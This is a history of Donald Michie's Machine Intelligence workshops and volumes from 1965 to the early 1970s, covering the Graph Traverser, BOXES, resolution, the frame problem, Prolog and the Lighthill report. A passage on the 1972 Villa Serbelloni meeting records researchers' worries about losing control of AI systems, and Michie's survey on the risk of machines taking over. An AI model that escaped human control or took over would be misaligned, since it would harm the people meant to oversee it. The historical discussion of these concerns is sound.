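# The Machine Intelligence Workshops and Book Series Founded by Donald Michie

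## How the workshops began in Edinburgh, 1965 to 1967

The Machine Intelligence workshops are a series of research meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) that Donald Michie founded at the University of Edinburgh in September 1965. The papers from each early meeting were published in a numbered book. Nineteen volumes had appeared by 2002, and workshops under the same name met again in 2016 and 2019. "Machine intelligence" was Michie's preferred name for AI. The workshops and volumes are usually abbreviated as MI and a number, so MI4 means both the 1968 workshop and its 1969 volume.

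Michie came to computing through wartime codebreaking in Max Newman's group at Bletchley Park. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), he came to believe there that people could build machines that think and learn. He then trained as a geneticist. In 1963, when he was Edinburgh's Reader in Surgical Science, he started a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. The university turned the group into the Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965, with Michie as director, and the first workshop followed eight months later. In October 1966 the unit became part of a larger Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Michie had persuaded Richard Gregory, who studied perception, and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins to leave Cambridge and join him.

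In *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, Williams, Galanos and Yang list the city among the few centres in the world then working on AI, with Stanford, MIT and what is now Carnegie Mellon. Two of the three write from Edinburgh, so local pride may have influenced them, but any list of such centres would be short. They add that a large grant from Britain's Science Research Council, which Michie, Gregory and Longuet-Higgins held jointly, paid for the new department.

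### The meetings and the first three volumes

According to the introduction to the first volume, the workshop was meant to fill the gap between large symposia and private conversations among researchers. It lasted a week, and the organisers limited it as far as possible to people actively contributing to the subject. Michie's own unit hosted it.

Imperial College London's *The Machine Intelligence series* lists a different co-editor with Michie for each of the first two volumes and none for the third. Bernard Meltzer, often named with Michie in accounts of the early series, became co-editor only with volume 4 and stayed until volume 7. Jean Hayes, who married Michie in 1971, co-edited volumes 9 to 12. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Jean Hayes Michie* describes her as a research associate at Edinburgh.

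| Volume | Workshop | Published | Editors | Publisher | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI1 | September 1965 | 1967 | N. L. Collins and Michie | Oliver & Boyd | 17 |
| MI2 | September 1966 | 1968 | Ella Dale and Michie | Oliver & Boyd | 14 |
| MI3 | September 1967 | 1968 | Michie | Edinburgh University Press | 24 |

The first two books appeared two calendar years after their meetings, and the third appeared the year after its meeting.

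The first volume drew mostly on people working in Britain. Its contents, reproduced in the Centre for Computing History's *Machine Intelligence Volume 1*, cover a much wider range of subjects than a later reader would expect from the title. Four of the seventeen chapters are about programming languages and compilers. Others deal with speech recognition, the storage of words in memory, and a program by E. W. Elcock and A. M. Murray in Aberdeen that learned to play the board game Go-Moku. Gregory contributed a chapter called "Will seeing machines have illusions?". In 1965 nobody had settled the boundary between AI and the rest of computing, and researchers who wanted to write intelligent programs often had to build the programming tools first.

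*Machine Intelligence Volume 2* includes a reference manual for POP-2, a programming language by Rod Burstall and Robin Popplestone of the Edinburgh group. Popplestone explained the language's design in the next volume. Howe credits POP-2 with supporting much of the AI research and teaching that followed in the United Kingdom. Volume 2 also includes "A five-year plan for automatic chess" by I. J. Good, who had worked with Michie at Bletchley Park.

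By the third meeting, the group of contributors had widened. Imperial College London's *Machine Intelligence Volume 3* has chapters by J. A. Robinson and Saul Amarel from the United States and by V. I. Varshavsky from the Soviet Union. Amarel reformulated several times the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, to show how much a problem's difficulty depends on how it is written down. In the same volume, James Thorne, Paul Bratley and Hamish Dewar described a program for parsing English sentences. It used what later became known as an augmented transition network, in which the program moves from state to state as it reads each word and records what it has found so far. Williams and colleagues call it an important precursor of the better-known parser that William Woods published in 1970.

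### Heuristic search and the Graph Traverser

A computer could solve many problems by trying every option, but this would take too long. Heuristic search first explores the options that a rule of thumb scores as most promising. For example, a walker without a map who wants to reach a tower on the skyline can take, at each junction, the street that points most nearly towards it. Sometimes this leads to a dead end and the walker has to go back, but it is still faster than walking every street in town.

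Burstall wrote in MI1 about a more practical case, the design of electricity distribution networks. An exact method existed, but the calculation grew exponentially with the number of stations and became impracticable beyond nine or ten. Burstall's heuristic program handled sixteen. Its designs were not always the best possible, but they compared well with those of experienced engineers. This comparison comes from *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program* (Doran and Michie, 1966), the fullest early account of the Edinburgh group's own attempt at a general method.

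The Graph Traverser treated a problem as a network of states, with a link wherever one legal move led from one state to another. A user supplied two procedures. The first listed all the states one move away from a given state, which Doran and Michie called "developing" it. The second gave each state a score, meant to be lower the closer the state was to the goal. The program repeatedly developed the lowest-scoring state that it had found but not yet developed. Only the two procedures were specific to the puzzle, so the same program could work on different kinds of problems.

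Their main test was the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide about in a three-by-three frame with one empty square. Here is an easy starting position, with the goal that Doran and Michie used:

```
start      goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 . 4      8 . 4
7 6 5      7 6 5
```

The score has two parts. The position count, P, adds up how many squares each tile is from its home, ignoring any tiles in the way. In the start position, tiles 1 and 2 are one square out and tile 8 is two squares out, so P is 4. The sequence count, S, checks the order of the tiles clockwise round the edge, skipping the empty square. Each tile not followed by its proper successor adds 2, and a tile in the centre adds 1. Here 2, 8 and 7 are followed by the wrong tile, so S is 6. The total is P + wS, where w is a weight the experimenter sets. With w at 9, one of the values Doran and Michie tried, the start position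 scores 4 + 54 = 58.

Four moves are possible from there:

| Move | P | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 down | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 right | 5 | 7 | 68 |
| 4 left | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 6 up | 5 | 9 | 86 |

The program develops the position that scores 30, which yields two new positions, one scoring 29 (tile 2 moves right) and one scoring 31 (tile 3 moves left). It develops the position scoring 29 and finds one scoring 28, from which it reaches the goal. The position scoring 31 stays in memory throughout. If every new score had been above 31, the program would have returned to that position, however far it was from the current one.

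P. D. A. Schofield, also at Edinburgh, had solved the eight-puzzle completely by working outwards from the goal through all 20,160 positions with an empty centre, and he reported the result in MI1. The hardest of these positions need 30 moves. Doran and Michie ran the Graph Traverser on twelve of them and used Schofield's distances to compare its solutions with the shortest possible. Using the position count alone, it developed about 277 positions on average and found solutions of about 60 moves. With the sequence count added at a weight of 9, it developed about 66 positions and found solutions of about 43 moves. Doran and Michie had half expected a trade-off between a short search and a short solution, but they found no evidence of one, as the better scores shortened both.

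The program took 43 moves where 30 would do. The ratio of moves needed to moves taken, averaged over the twelve positions, was 72%. Groups of people new to the puzzle scored 30 to 40%, and people who knew it well, including Doran and Michie, scored 70 to 90%. Doran and Michie did not make much of this, since their program could keep hundreds of positions in memory, by their estimate ten times as many as a human solver can. They thought the ease of adapting the program to new problems was more significant.

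Doran and Michie also reported where the method struggled. On the fifteen-puzzle, the four-by-four version, a score based on position alone left single tiles far from their correct places, blocked by tiles that were already correct. It also rated positions with two neighbouring tiles reversed as nearly solved, although fixing them means moving many other tiles out of place. Doran and Michie added a term to the score by hand for each fault and tried 27 combinations of weights. The best combination solved six of ten random positions within a limit of 500 stored states, and a full search took about four minutes on an Elliott 503 computer. On another sliding puzzle, the Passalong, a simple score worked almost perfectly for one layout, but most of the search was wasted on the next three. In a small algebra task, where the program had to turn one expression into another by reordering and rebracketing,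 it found a route of nine steps, one more than the best route known by hand.

The intelligence therefore lay largely in the score, which a person had to invent. Doran and Michie hoped that the program might take over at least the tuning. They proposed a measure called penetrance, which is the share of developed positions that end up on the path. It is near 100% for a search that goes straight to its target and low for one that develops many positions off the path. The program can calculate penetrance even halfway through a problem, without having the best solution for comparison, and on the fifteen-puzzle the penetrance of a first search correlated with success in the next. A program could in principle use this measure to adjust its own weights, but it did not yet do so in the 1966 experiments. Michie took up the theme in "Strategy-building with the Graph Traverser" in MI1, and Doran reported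 further developments in MI2.

### BOXES

Michie had already built a noughts-and-crosses player, MENACE, that learned from the results of its games. He made it in 1961, without ready access to a computer, from about 300 matchboxes, one for each state of the game. Coloured beads inside each box stood for the possible moves. After every game, Michie changed the number of beads according to the result, so that moves that had led to wins became more likely.

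In MI2 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the idea to a physical control problem. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge, and the cart runs on a short straight track. At each moment the controller must push the cart left or right, always with the same force. It has no built-in knowledge of mechanics and receives no advice. The only signal comes when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of the track. By then the controller has made many decisions, and any of them may have been the mistake.

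Unlike noughts and crosses, a moving pole has infinitely many possible states. Michie and Chambers therefore divided the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning rate, into a few intervals each. Each combination of intervals is a "box", so three intervals per quantity would give 81 boxes. Treating all situations in a box alike makes the problem small enough to learn, but it is crude because two situations in the same box may call for opposite pushes.

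Each box records how often it has pushed left and right, and how long the run lasted after each push. When a run ends in failure, every box that took part updates its records, and the next time the pole enters a box, the box picks the push with the better record. Suppose a box has tried left ten times, with runs lasting 40 more steps on average, and right four times, with an average of 70. It will push right. If the pole then falls after five steps, the average for right drops to 57, still above the 40 for left. After four such failures it is down to 37.5, and the box switches to left. Instead of a plain average, the actual rule gave recent runs more weight than old ones, because the other boxes' choices had changed in the meantime, and it made some allowance for a push with few trials.

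Researchers now call this kind of trial-and-error method reinforcement learning. The University of New South Wales' *BOXES* ranks the algorithm among the first examples. That page comes from a group with ties to Michie, but Hu and Fellman (1994), who built hardware for the pole-and-cart task, also trace their algorithm to Michie and Chambers, through a refinement by Andrew Barto and colleagues. The refined version includes an "adaptive critic", which learns to predict trouble so the controller can correct itself during a run without waiting for the pole to fall. The original was not especially quick to learn, and the New South Wales group offers a simpler modification that needs fewer trials. The series returned to BOXES in volume 13.

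### Resolution and the arrival of Meltzer

The other line of work that grew through the first three volumes was automatic theorem proving, and most of it concerned resolution, a single rule of logical inference that Robinson had published in 1965. A program using resolution proves a statement by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Take three sentences:

1. Either x is not a parent of y, or x is older than y.
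2. Ada is a parent of Ben.
3. Ada is not older than Ben.

Sentence 3 denies what the program is to prove. With Ada substituted for x and Ben for y, the second half of sentence 1 contradicts sentence 3. The rule removes the contradictory pair and keeps what remains, "Ada is not a parent of Ben." This contradicts sentence 2, so applying the rule again leaves nothing. The empty result shows that the three sentences contradict one another, so Ada must be older than Ben.

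Resolution suits a computer because one rule, applied repeatedly, replaces the many rules of a logic textbook. The program must still choose which sentences to combine. This is easy with three sentences, but with hundreds it can go on deriving true but useless consequences indefinitely. This is another search problem, as the chapter titles reflect. David Luckham introduced the principle to the series in MI1. J. L. Darlington followed in MI2 with "Some theorem-proving strategies based on the resolution principle", and MI3 has five chapters on theorem proving, including Robinson's generalisation of his rule and Luckham on "tree-paring" strategies.

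Two of those five are by Meltzer, a reader in electrical engineering at Edinburgh who had turned to mathematical logic. In the mid-1960s he set up the Metamathematics Unit to work on automated reasoning. *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* (Moore and Wirth, 2013) lists Robert Kowalski, Pat Hayes and Moore himself among the people who later worked there. The unit was separate from Michie's department until the university brought both into a new School of Artificial Intelligence after 1970. Meltzer therefore first contributed to the series from a neighbouring group, with his own subject and soon his own students. When he joined Michie as editor for the 1968 workshop, logic was already taking up more of the programme.

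## The major papers of 1968 to 1971

Edinburgh University Press published all four of the volumes that Meltzer and Michie edited together.

| Volume | Workshop | Published | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI4 | 1968 | 1969 | 26 |
| MI5 | 1969 | 1969 | 29 |
| MI6 | 1970 | 1971 | 25 |
| MI7 | 1971 | 1972 | 25 |

Kowalski (2024), in *The Marseille-Edinburgh Connection*, recalls that most participants came from Britain and the United States, and calls the fourth workshop exceptional. The contents list in *Machine Intelligence Volume 4* supports this, at least on theorem proving. J. A. Robinson, Donald Loveland and Larry Wos contributed from the United States, and Dag Prawitz from Sweden. Robinson, in *Logic Programming*, credits Prawitz with reviving unification in 1960. Unification, which is central to resolution, finds substitutions that make two expressions identical. Varshavsky contributed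 again from the Soviet Union, on groups of simple automata. *Machine Intelligence Volume 6* has a chapter by the Leningrad logician Sergei Maslov, and in the chapter before it Donald Kuehner of Edinburgh compares Maslov's "inverse method" of proof with resolution.

### The frame problem

The best-known paper in the series came from John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, and Pat Hayes, a doctoral student in Meltzer's unit. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what a program must know about the world in order to work out what to do. Their answer was a notation, the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the world at one instant. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether a door is open. An action takes the world from one situation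 to another, so result(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that follows when a robot does *a* in situation *s*. (The original notation also names who is acting.)

Suppose a robot is in a room with a door, a lamp and a box. Four fluents describe the room: the door is open, the lamp is on, the box is red, the box is by the window. The robot has four actions, each of which makes one of these true. The effect of switching on the lamp is easy to write:

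```
on(lamp, result(switch, s))
```

Now suppose that the box is red, and the robot opens the door and then switches on the lamp. Is the box still red? Nothing in the four effect statements settles the matter, because they describe only what each action changes. The program needs two more statements:

```
if red(box, s) then red(box, result(open, s))
if red(box, s) then red(box, result(switch, s))
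```

Four actions and four fluents make sixteen pairs. In four of these, the action changes the fluent. Each of the other twelve needs a statement that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. In general, *n* actions and *m* fluents may need nearly *mn* such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, that is close to 100,000, almost all of which no person would think of saying. To carry 1,000 facts through a ten-step plan, the program must also make about 10,000 inferences from these statements just to establish that most of the facts have not changed.

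To prove that one person could telephone another, McCarthy and Hayes had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They named this difficulty the frame problem. Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, later extended the name to the broader puzzle of how any thinker knows which facts are relevant to a decision.

Two early responses appeared in *Machine Intelligence 7* (1972). Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute wrote about robot planning with STRIPS, a program that listed the facts each action adds or deletes and left everything else unchanged. This works well, but the assumption that nothing else changes is part of the program, not the logic. Erik Sandewall, from Sweden, tried to build it into the logic with a rule that a fact persists unless the program can show that it has changed. Ordinary logic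 has no such rule, since adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Under Sandewall's rule, learning that somebody has painted a red box must remove the conclusion that it is still red.

Logicians worked out systems for this kind of reasoning around 1980, but in 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how easily they go wrong. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A rule to assume as little change as possible permits the expected ending, but it equally permits one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives, since each story contains one unexplained or unwanted change. Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 returned to ordinary logic, with one statement for each fluent. For example, the box is red after an action if the action was painting it red, or if it was already red and the action was not painting it another colour. The room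 then needs four statements instead of sixteen, and the larger example needs 1,000. However, the author must know every action that can affect each fact, and indirect effects, such as the lamp moving because it stands on the box, need further work.

### Plotkin's least general generalisation

Resolution goes from general statements to particular ones by substituting for variables. Robin Popplestone suggested to Gordon Plotkin, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, that the reverse operation might help a program learn. Plotkin developed the idea in a short paper in *Machine Intelligence 5*.

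One expression generalises another if some substitution for its variables produces the other. The least general generalisation of two expressions covers both and is as specific as possible, so that every other expression covering both also covers it. To find it, a program reads the two expressions side by side:

```
p(a, f(a))
p(b, f(b))
```

The expressions p(a, f(a)) and p(b, f(b)) both begin with p, so p stays. Their first arguments, a and b, differ, so the program replaces them with a variable, X, and records that X stands for this pair. Both second arguments begin with f, so f stays. Inside f, the program finds a and b paired again and reuses X, so the result is p(X, f(X)).

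The method is valuable because it reuses the same variable. For example, if p means "trusts" and f means "the father of", the facts that Ann trusts Ann's father and that Ben trusts Ben's father generalise to p(X, f(X)), that everyone trusts their own father. A new variable in the second place would give p(X, f(Y)), that everyone trusts everyone's father, which also covers both facts but is far more general than they support.

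John Reynolds described the same operation independently in the same volume. Plotkin extended the operation from single facts to clauses, which can express rules. In his thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, he showed that any two clauses have a least general generalisation when there is no background knowledge. In MI6 he considered generalisation relative to such knowledge, where a least general generalisation does not always exist.

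The method can also miss an obvious pattern. From the rules "if Ann is a Smith, so is her father's father" and "if Ben is a Smith, so is his father", the natural generalisation is that the father of a Smith is a Smith. This gives the second rule directly and the first when applied twice. Plotkin's method instead finds that if anyone is a Smith, everyone's father is a Smith, because it compares the written form of the rules and does not consider applying a rule to its own result. Researchers in inductive logic programming took up the problem two decades later.

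### Turing's report on intelligent machinery

MI5 opens with *Intelligent machinery* (1969), a report on learning that Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948. He suggested that an infant's brain is largely an "unorganised machine" and that education organises it. One of his models was a network of simple units connected at random, each of which combined two incoming signals into one. In a more elaborate version, outside interference could open or close the connections.

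Turing described training most precisely for another design, the P-type machine, which starts with an incomplete table of instructions. When the table gives no action for a state, the machine chooses one at random and records it provisionally. A "pain" signal deletes all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing managed, on paper, to train one machine to behave as a universal computer, though he admitted that his procedure was not much like teaching a child. The method resembles Michie's matchboxes and has the same difficulty as BOXES, since one pain signal can delete good choices along with the bad one.

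The report went unpublished for twenty years. Bibliographies of Turing's work list a printing in 1968, in the anthology *Cybernetics: Key Papers*, edited by C. R. Evans and A. D. J. Robertson, although the MI5 editors presented the report as never before published. The archive at King's College, Cambridge dates the MI5 version to December 1969, so it seems to have appeared second, about a year later, but it reached the people most likely to use the report. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, noted that the birth of AI had been dated from this paper, which he placed in 1947.

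### Heuristic DENDRAL

Most of these papers were attempts to find methods that would apply to any subject. The program Heuristic DENDRAL, which Bruce Buchanan, Georgia Sutherland and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford described in MI4, dealt only with chemistry. Its task was to work out how the atoms in an unknown compound were joined, given the compound's chemical formula and mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records how many of each mass it detects.

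The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had devised a way to list every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms without repetition. There are usually too many arrangements to test, so the program first searched the spectrum for patterns that chemists recognise. It used these patterns to list the pieces that the molecule had to contain and those that it could not contain. It then generated only the structures that fitted both lists, predicted a rough spectrum for each, and ranked them by how well the prediction matched the real one.

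Ketones show why the first stage matters. In a ketone, a carbon-oxygen group of mass 28 sits inside a chain of carbon atoms, which tends to break on one side of the group or the other. The charged fragment keeps the group in both cases, so the masses of the two possible fragments add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28. If a ketone with the formula C8H16O, which has mass 128, produces peaks at 57 and 99, these add up to 156, or 128 plus 28. Subtracting 28 from each peak leaves 29 and 71, the masses of groups with two and five carbon atoms. The formula fits 33 ketones, but the program only has to generate and compare the eight that have two carbons on one side and five on the other.

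The reduction is greater for larger molecules. In later work on amines, a family of compounds containing nitrogen, the group reported a case with twenty carbon atoms and 14,715,813 possible structures. The mass spectrum reduced these to 1,284,792, and nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about where the hydrogen atoms are, reduced them to one.

At this stage the program handled only simple families of molecules, and chemists had to supply the rules for each. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg saw this dependence as the main lesson. In MI6 they argued that general problem solvers were too weak to produce expert performance, and pointed out that people, too, excel only in fields they know well. By MI7 the group had begun work on a program that would find such rules itself.

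### The dispute over resolution

In the late 1960s, resolution was the leading candidate for a general method. McCarthy's student Cordell Green had shown in MI4 how it could answer questions as well as check proofs. In the earlier example, Ada is Ben's parent. Asked who is older than Ben, the program assumes that nobody is and looks for a contradiction as before. Green added a term to that assumption to record the substitutions made along the way. When the program finds the contradiction, only this term is left, and it reads "answer: Ada". Green soon extended the idea to planning robot actions and writing programs.

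Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, calls this perhaps the first high point of logic in AI, but he also calls the theorem provers Green had to use "intolerably redundant, combinatorially explosive, and unnatural in behavior". Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky at MIT thought the approach was wrong. They wanted to represent knowledge as procedures, which specify what to do with a fact and when. Their student Carl Hewitt designed a language for this, Planner. While a logician writes "*x* is older than *y* if *x* is a parent of *y*" and leaves its use to the theorem prover, a Planner programmer chooses among procedures such as "to show that *x* is older, try to show that *x* is a parent" or "on learning that *x* is a parent, record that *x* is older". Another MIT student, Terry Winograd, used part of Planner in SHRDLU, a program that discussed a tabletop of toy blocks in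 English, moved them on request, and impressed people more than any resolution program had.

The two sides met at the 1970 workshop. According to an often repeated story, Papert announced a talk called "The Irrelevance of Resolution" and then sent telegrams on alternate days saying he was, or was not, coming. Michie muttered something about the relevance of irresolution. A nervous student, Gerald Sussman, came to give the talk in Papert's place. Papert arrived by taxi just as it ended and gave it again himself.

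The story comes from Maarten van Emden, a Dutch researcher who contributed a chapter on data compression to MI6 and told it in a 2006 memoir. *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs* (Hewitt, 2009) reprints his account alongside a 2008 account by Kowalski, which cites van Emden. By his account, van Emden skipped Sussman's lecture, arrived late for the next talk and had only a vague idea of what the quarrel was about. He saw Papert lecturing from a seat in the audience, but some of the rest must be hearsay, recalled 36 years later. Kowalski, who was then working at Edinburgh, confirms that both men attacked the use of logic and left no paper for the proceedings, and neither name appears in the contents of MI6.

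Van Emden calls the effect on Edinburgh's resolution researchers traumatic, and Kowalski writes that work on resolution declined sharply worldwide. Hayes returned from Stanford newly convinced of the procedural view, and he and Kowalski abandoned their unfinished book on theorem proving. The series shows no sudden collapse, as MI7 still has five chapters under "computational logic". Elsewhere in that volume, Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch used a proof-checking program to verify more than half of a proof that a simple compiler is correct.

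### Logic as a programming language

Kowalski believed that the fault lay with the early theorem provers rather than with logic. The usual form of resolution would try to prove a rule's conditions in every possible order. Three conditions have 6 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. In 1971 he and Kuehner published SL-resolution, a version that picks one order and ignores the rest. He later argued that most of Green's examples would have run far better with that change.

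In the summer of that year Kowalski visited Alain Colmerauer in Marseille, whose group was building a program to answer questions in French. They found that SL-resolution, given a grammar written in logic, would parse sentences. On a second visit in 1972, Kowalski looked for ways of writing arithmetic that a theorem prover could use efficiently. Addition takes two clauses, where s(X) means the number after X:

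```
plus(0, Y, Y)
plus(s(X), Y, s(Z)) if plus(X, Y, Z)
```

The two clauses are true statements about numbers: zero plus Y is Y, and if X plus Y is Z, then the number after X, plus Y, is the number after Z. They are also a program. To add 2 and 1, the theorem prover looks for a W that satisfies plus(s(s(0)), s(0), W). The second clause makes W one more than the sum of 1 and 1. Applied again, it makes that sum one more than the sum of 0 and 1. The first clause gives the sum of 0 and 1 as 1, so W is 3. Every step is both an inference and a procedure call. The same clauses can be used to subtract, because the theorem prover can also look for the number that, plus 1, makes 3.

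Kowalski says he most values "the discovery that computation could be subsumed by deduction". Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel turned the approach into a working language, Prolog, in the same year. Some of Prolog's ideas had already appeared in the *Machine Intelligence* volumes. Absys, a language that J. M. Foster and E. W. Elcock of Aberdeen introduced in MI4, anticipated several of its features, including the ability to run a definition in more than one direction. In MI7, Robert Boyer and J Moore showed how a theorem prover can save memory by storing each new clause as a reference to its parent clauses and a record of the substitutions, instead of as a copy. Roussel built a version of this "structure sharing" into Prolog, and Kowalski later listed it among the advances without which logic programming would have had far less impact.

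Others disputed both the credit and the idea. Hayes had been arguing in Edinburgh that computation is controlled deduction, and he complained to Meltzer when Kowalski's letter arrived from Marseille. Kowalski concedes that Hayes received little credit, but says that they wanted different things. Hayes wanted to leave the logical description alone and give the theorem prover separate instructions for using it efficiently. In Prolog the theorem prover always works the same way, so a programmer who wants a faster program has to rewrite the logic. Hewitt, defending his own language, Planner, calls Prolog basically a subset of it. He also rejects the claim that all computation is deduction, because when several machines exchange messages, the order in which the messages arrive cannot always be deduced in advance. This is a serious objection to that claim, but not much of an objection to Prolog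 as a language. On Planner, Kowalski answers that the critics missed the new discovery, which was that clauses like the two above are enough for general programming, whereas Planner relied on Lisp, in which it was embedded. In his draft *The Importance of Logic Programming* (1984), McCarthy, who had invented Lisp, credits the invention to Colmerauer and Kowalski and calls Prolog a rival to Lisp.

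The MIT critics were still right that a general proof method needs guidance. Prolog follows one line of reasoning until it fails and only then tries another, so it can follow a useless line forever even when another would lead to an answer. The programmer has to arrange the clauses to prevent this. Kowalski found Prolog's search strategy hard to accept at first and came to appreciate it only around 1976. Volume 8, subtitled *Machine Representations of Knowledge* and edited by Elcock and Michie, appeared in 1977. It contains the admission that uniform methods of search and proof had not been enough.

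## Social questions, a new journal and the workshops abroad, 1969 to 1987

Participants in the 1969 workshop also heard an address by Jeremy Bray, a Labour MP who had trained as a mathematician and served as a junior minister at the Ministry of Technology. Afterwards they resolved to invite a paper every year on the social applications and implications of AI.

Richard Gregory gave the paper in 1970, the year he left Edinburgh for Bristol, and it opens the sixth volume. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traces Gregory's argument to his training in psychology, engineering and moral philosophy. Gregory said that psychologists had no agreed definition of intelligence, and that a machine's social effects would depend heavily on which kind of intelligence it had. He argued from the history of engineering that large effects can have unnoticed causes. Horse-drawn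 buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where residents fell ill. He thought the most important questions were about responsibility. He argued, for example, that nobody could decide whether to allow a machine to act as a judge by measuring its results, because the question is a moral one. He also suggested that machine intelligence should differ substantially from human intelligence, to avoid the worst effects on society.

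Lord Bowden, who ran the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology and had been an education minister, gave the address in 1971. By then Michie was planning a separate meeting on the subject.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie spent almost two years arranging this meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation, and sent it Gregory's paper to show what he had in mind. The foundation paid for the meeting and held it in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como. Ten men took part. Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green and J. A. Robinson had all written for the series. Peter Landin came from Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor".

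Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a full member of the conference, but William Olson, the villa's director, counted her among the participants' wives. Green's outline of the discussions leaves her out, so her contribution is now unknown. Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

The group discussed several dangers:

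- People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automatic systems that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or let a democratic majority tyrannise others through better means of detection, persuasion and coercion.
- Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it.

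Green's outline also lists a similar number of benefits, including help for artists and a better-informed public. It classes the possibility that people and computers would merge into "mixed societies" as controversial, neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

They disagreed mainly about what to do. Bobrow wanted governments to control access to large databases. Green's outline proposed more research on programs that could understand other programs. McCarthy thought it too early to speculate, and expected AI itself to make the consequences of different policies much clearer. Michie wanted education and debate, and later that year he recommended auditing computer programs. All of them signed a statement that committed nobody to any action. It said that computing was already having important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

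Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that 1972 was too early, and attributes the claim partly to fear for research funds. Some evidence supports this in Michie's case. In April 1971 he described the meeting entirely in terms of threats, such as unemployment and military dangers. Its terms of reference later included benefits, and its title changed from the "social responsibility" of the researcher to the "social implications" of the research. In the meantime, Sir James Lighthill had begun to examine the field for the Science Research Council. But Balfour, a banker with no research grant to protect, also doubted that the time was right, so a person could hold this view without fearing for research funds.

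Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, asking when machines would match adult human intelligence, whether human culture would improve or decline as a result, and how great the risk was that machines would eventually take over. He put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in *Nature* in 1973. Of those who answered the question about a takeover, about half considered the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few overwhelming. This was an early example of a kind of survey that is now common. Michie treated social effects as something to forecast, whereas Gregory had argued that the hardest questions were not about quantities.

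Afterwards Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little interest. In 1974, 1975 and 1976 he tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai, but each time he failed to find the money or the participants. The yearly address did not last either. Volume 8 has three chapters on computers in education, but Volumes 8 to 10 have none on the wider social effects of AI. Michie did raise the subject at the 1977 workshop.

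### The journal and its effect on the series

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* grew out of suggestions made at one of the workshops and began in 1970 with Meltzer as editor. It could take work from anyone at any time, whereas the workshop volumes contained papers from people who had come to a meeting.

The journal soon attracted papers that might otherwise have gone into the volumes. In 1971 it published Kowalski and Kuehner's paper on SL-resolution and the main paper on the robot planner STRIPS, to which the STRIPS group's chapter in MI7 was a sequel. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which first met in 1969, gave researchers another place to publish. The volumes also took longer to appear. MI5 came out in the same year as its workshop, but MI11 took three years and MI12 took four.

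The series had readers outside computing. *On machine intelligence*, a bibliographic page for a book of Michie's essays, lists notices of volumes 1, 4 and 7 in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The *Mathematical Gazette* reviewed *Machine Intelligence 2* in 1970, and *Robotica*, a new journal for robot engineers, reviewed *Machine Intelligence 10* in 1983.

### The Lighthill report and the move abroad

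Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had not worked in AI. According to *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, Brian Flowers, the chairman of the Science Research Council, asked him for a personal opinion after reading a draft of the council's own review of computing, which recommended more support for machine intelligence. Lighthill delivered it in 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with replies from Michie and others. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but thought that the work meant to connect them, which he called "building robots", had achieved little. One of his main reasons was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively with the size of the problem. He was especially critical of Michie's research.

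Michie had tried to win Lighthill over. He put him in touch with American researchers, and wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". After the report was published, the editor of the SIGART Newsletter (1973), which served AI researchers in the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote of its "adverse impact" on the field, especially in Britain. He recommended a reply by Pat Hayes, which he said covered nearly all of his own criticisms and more.

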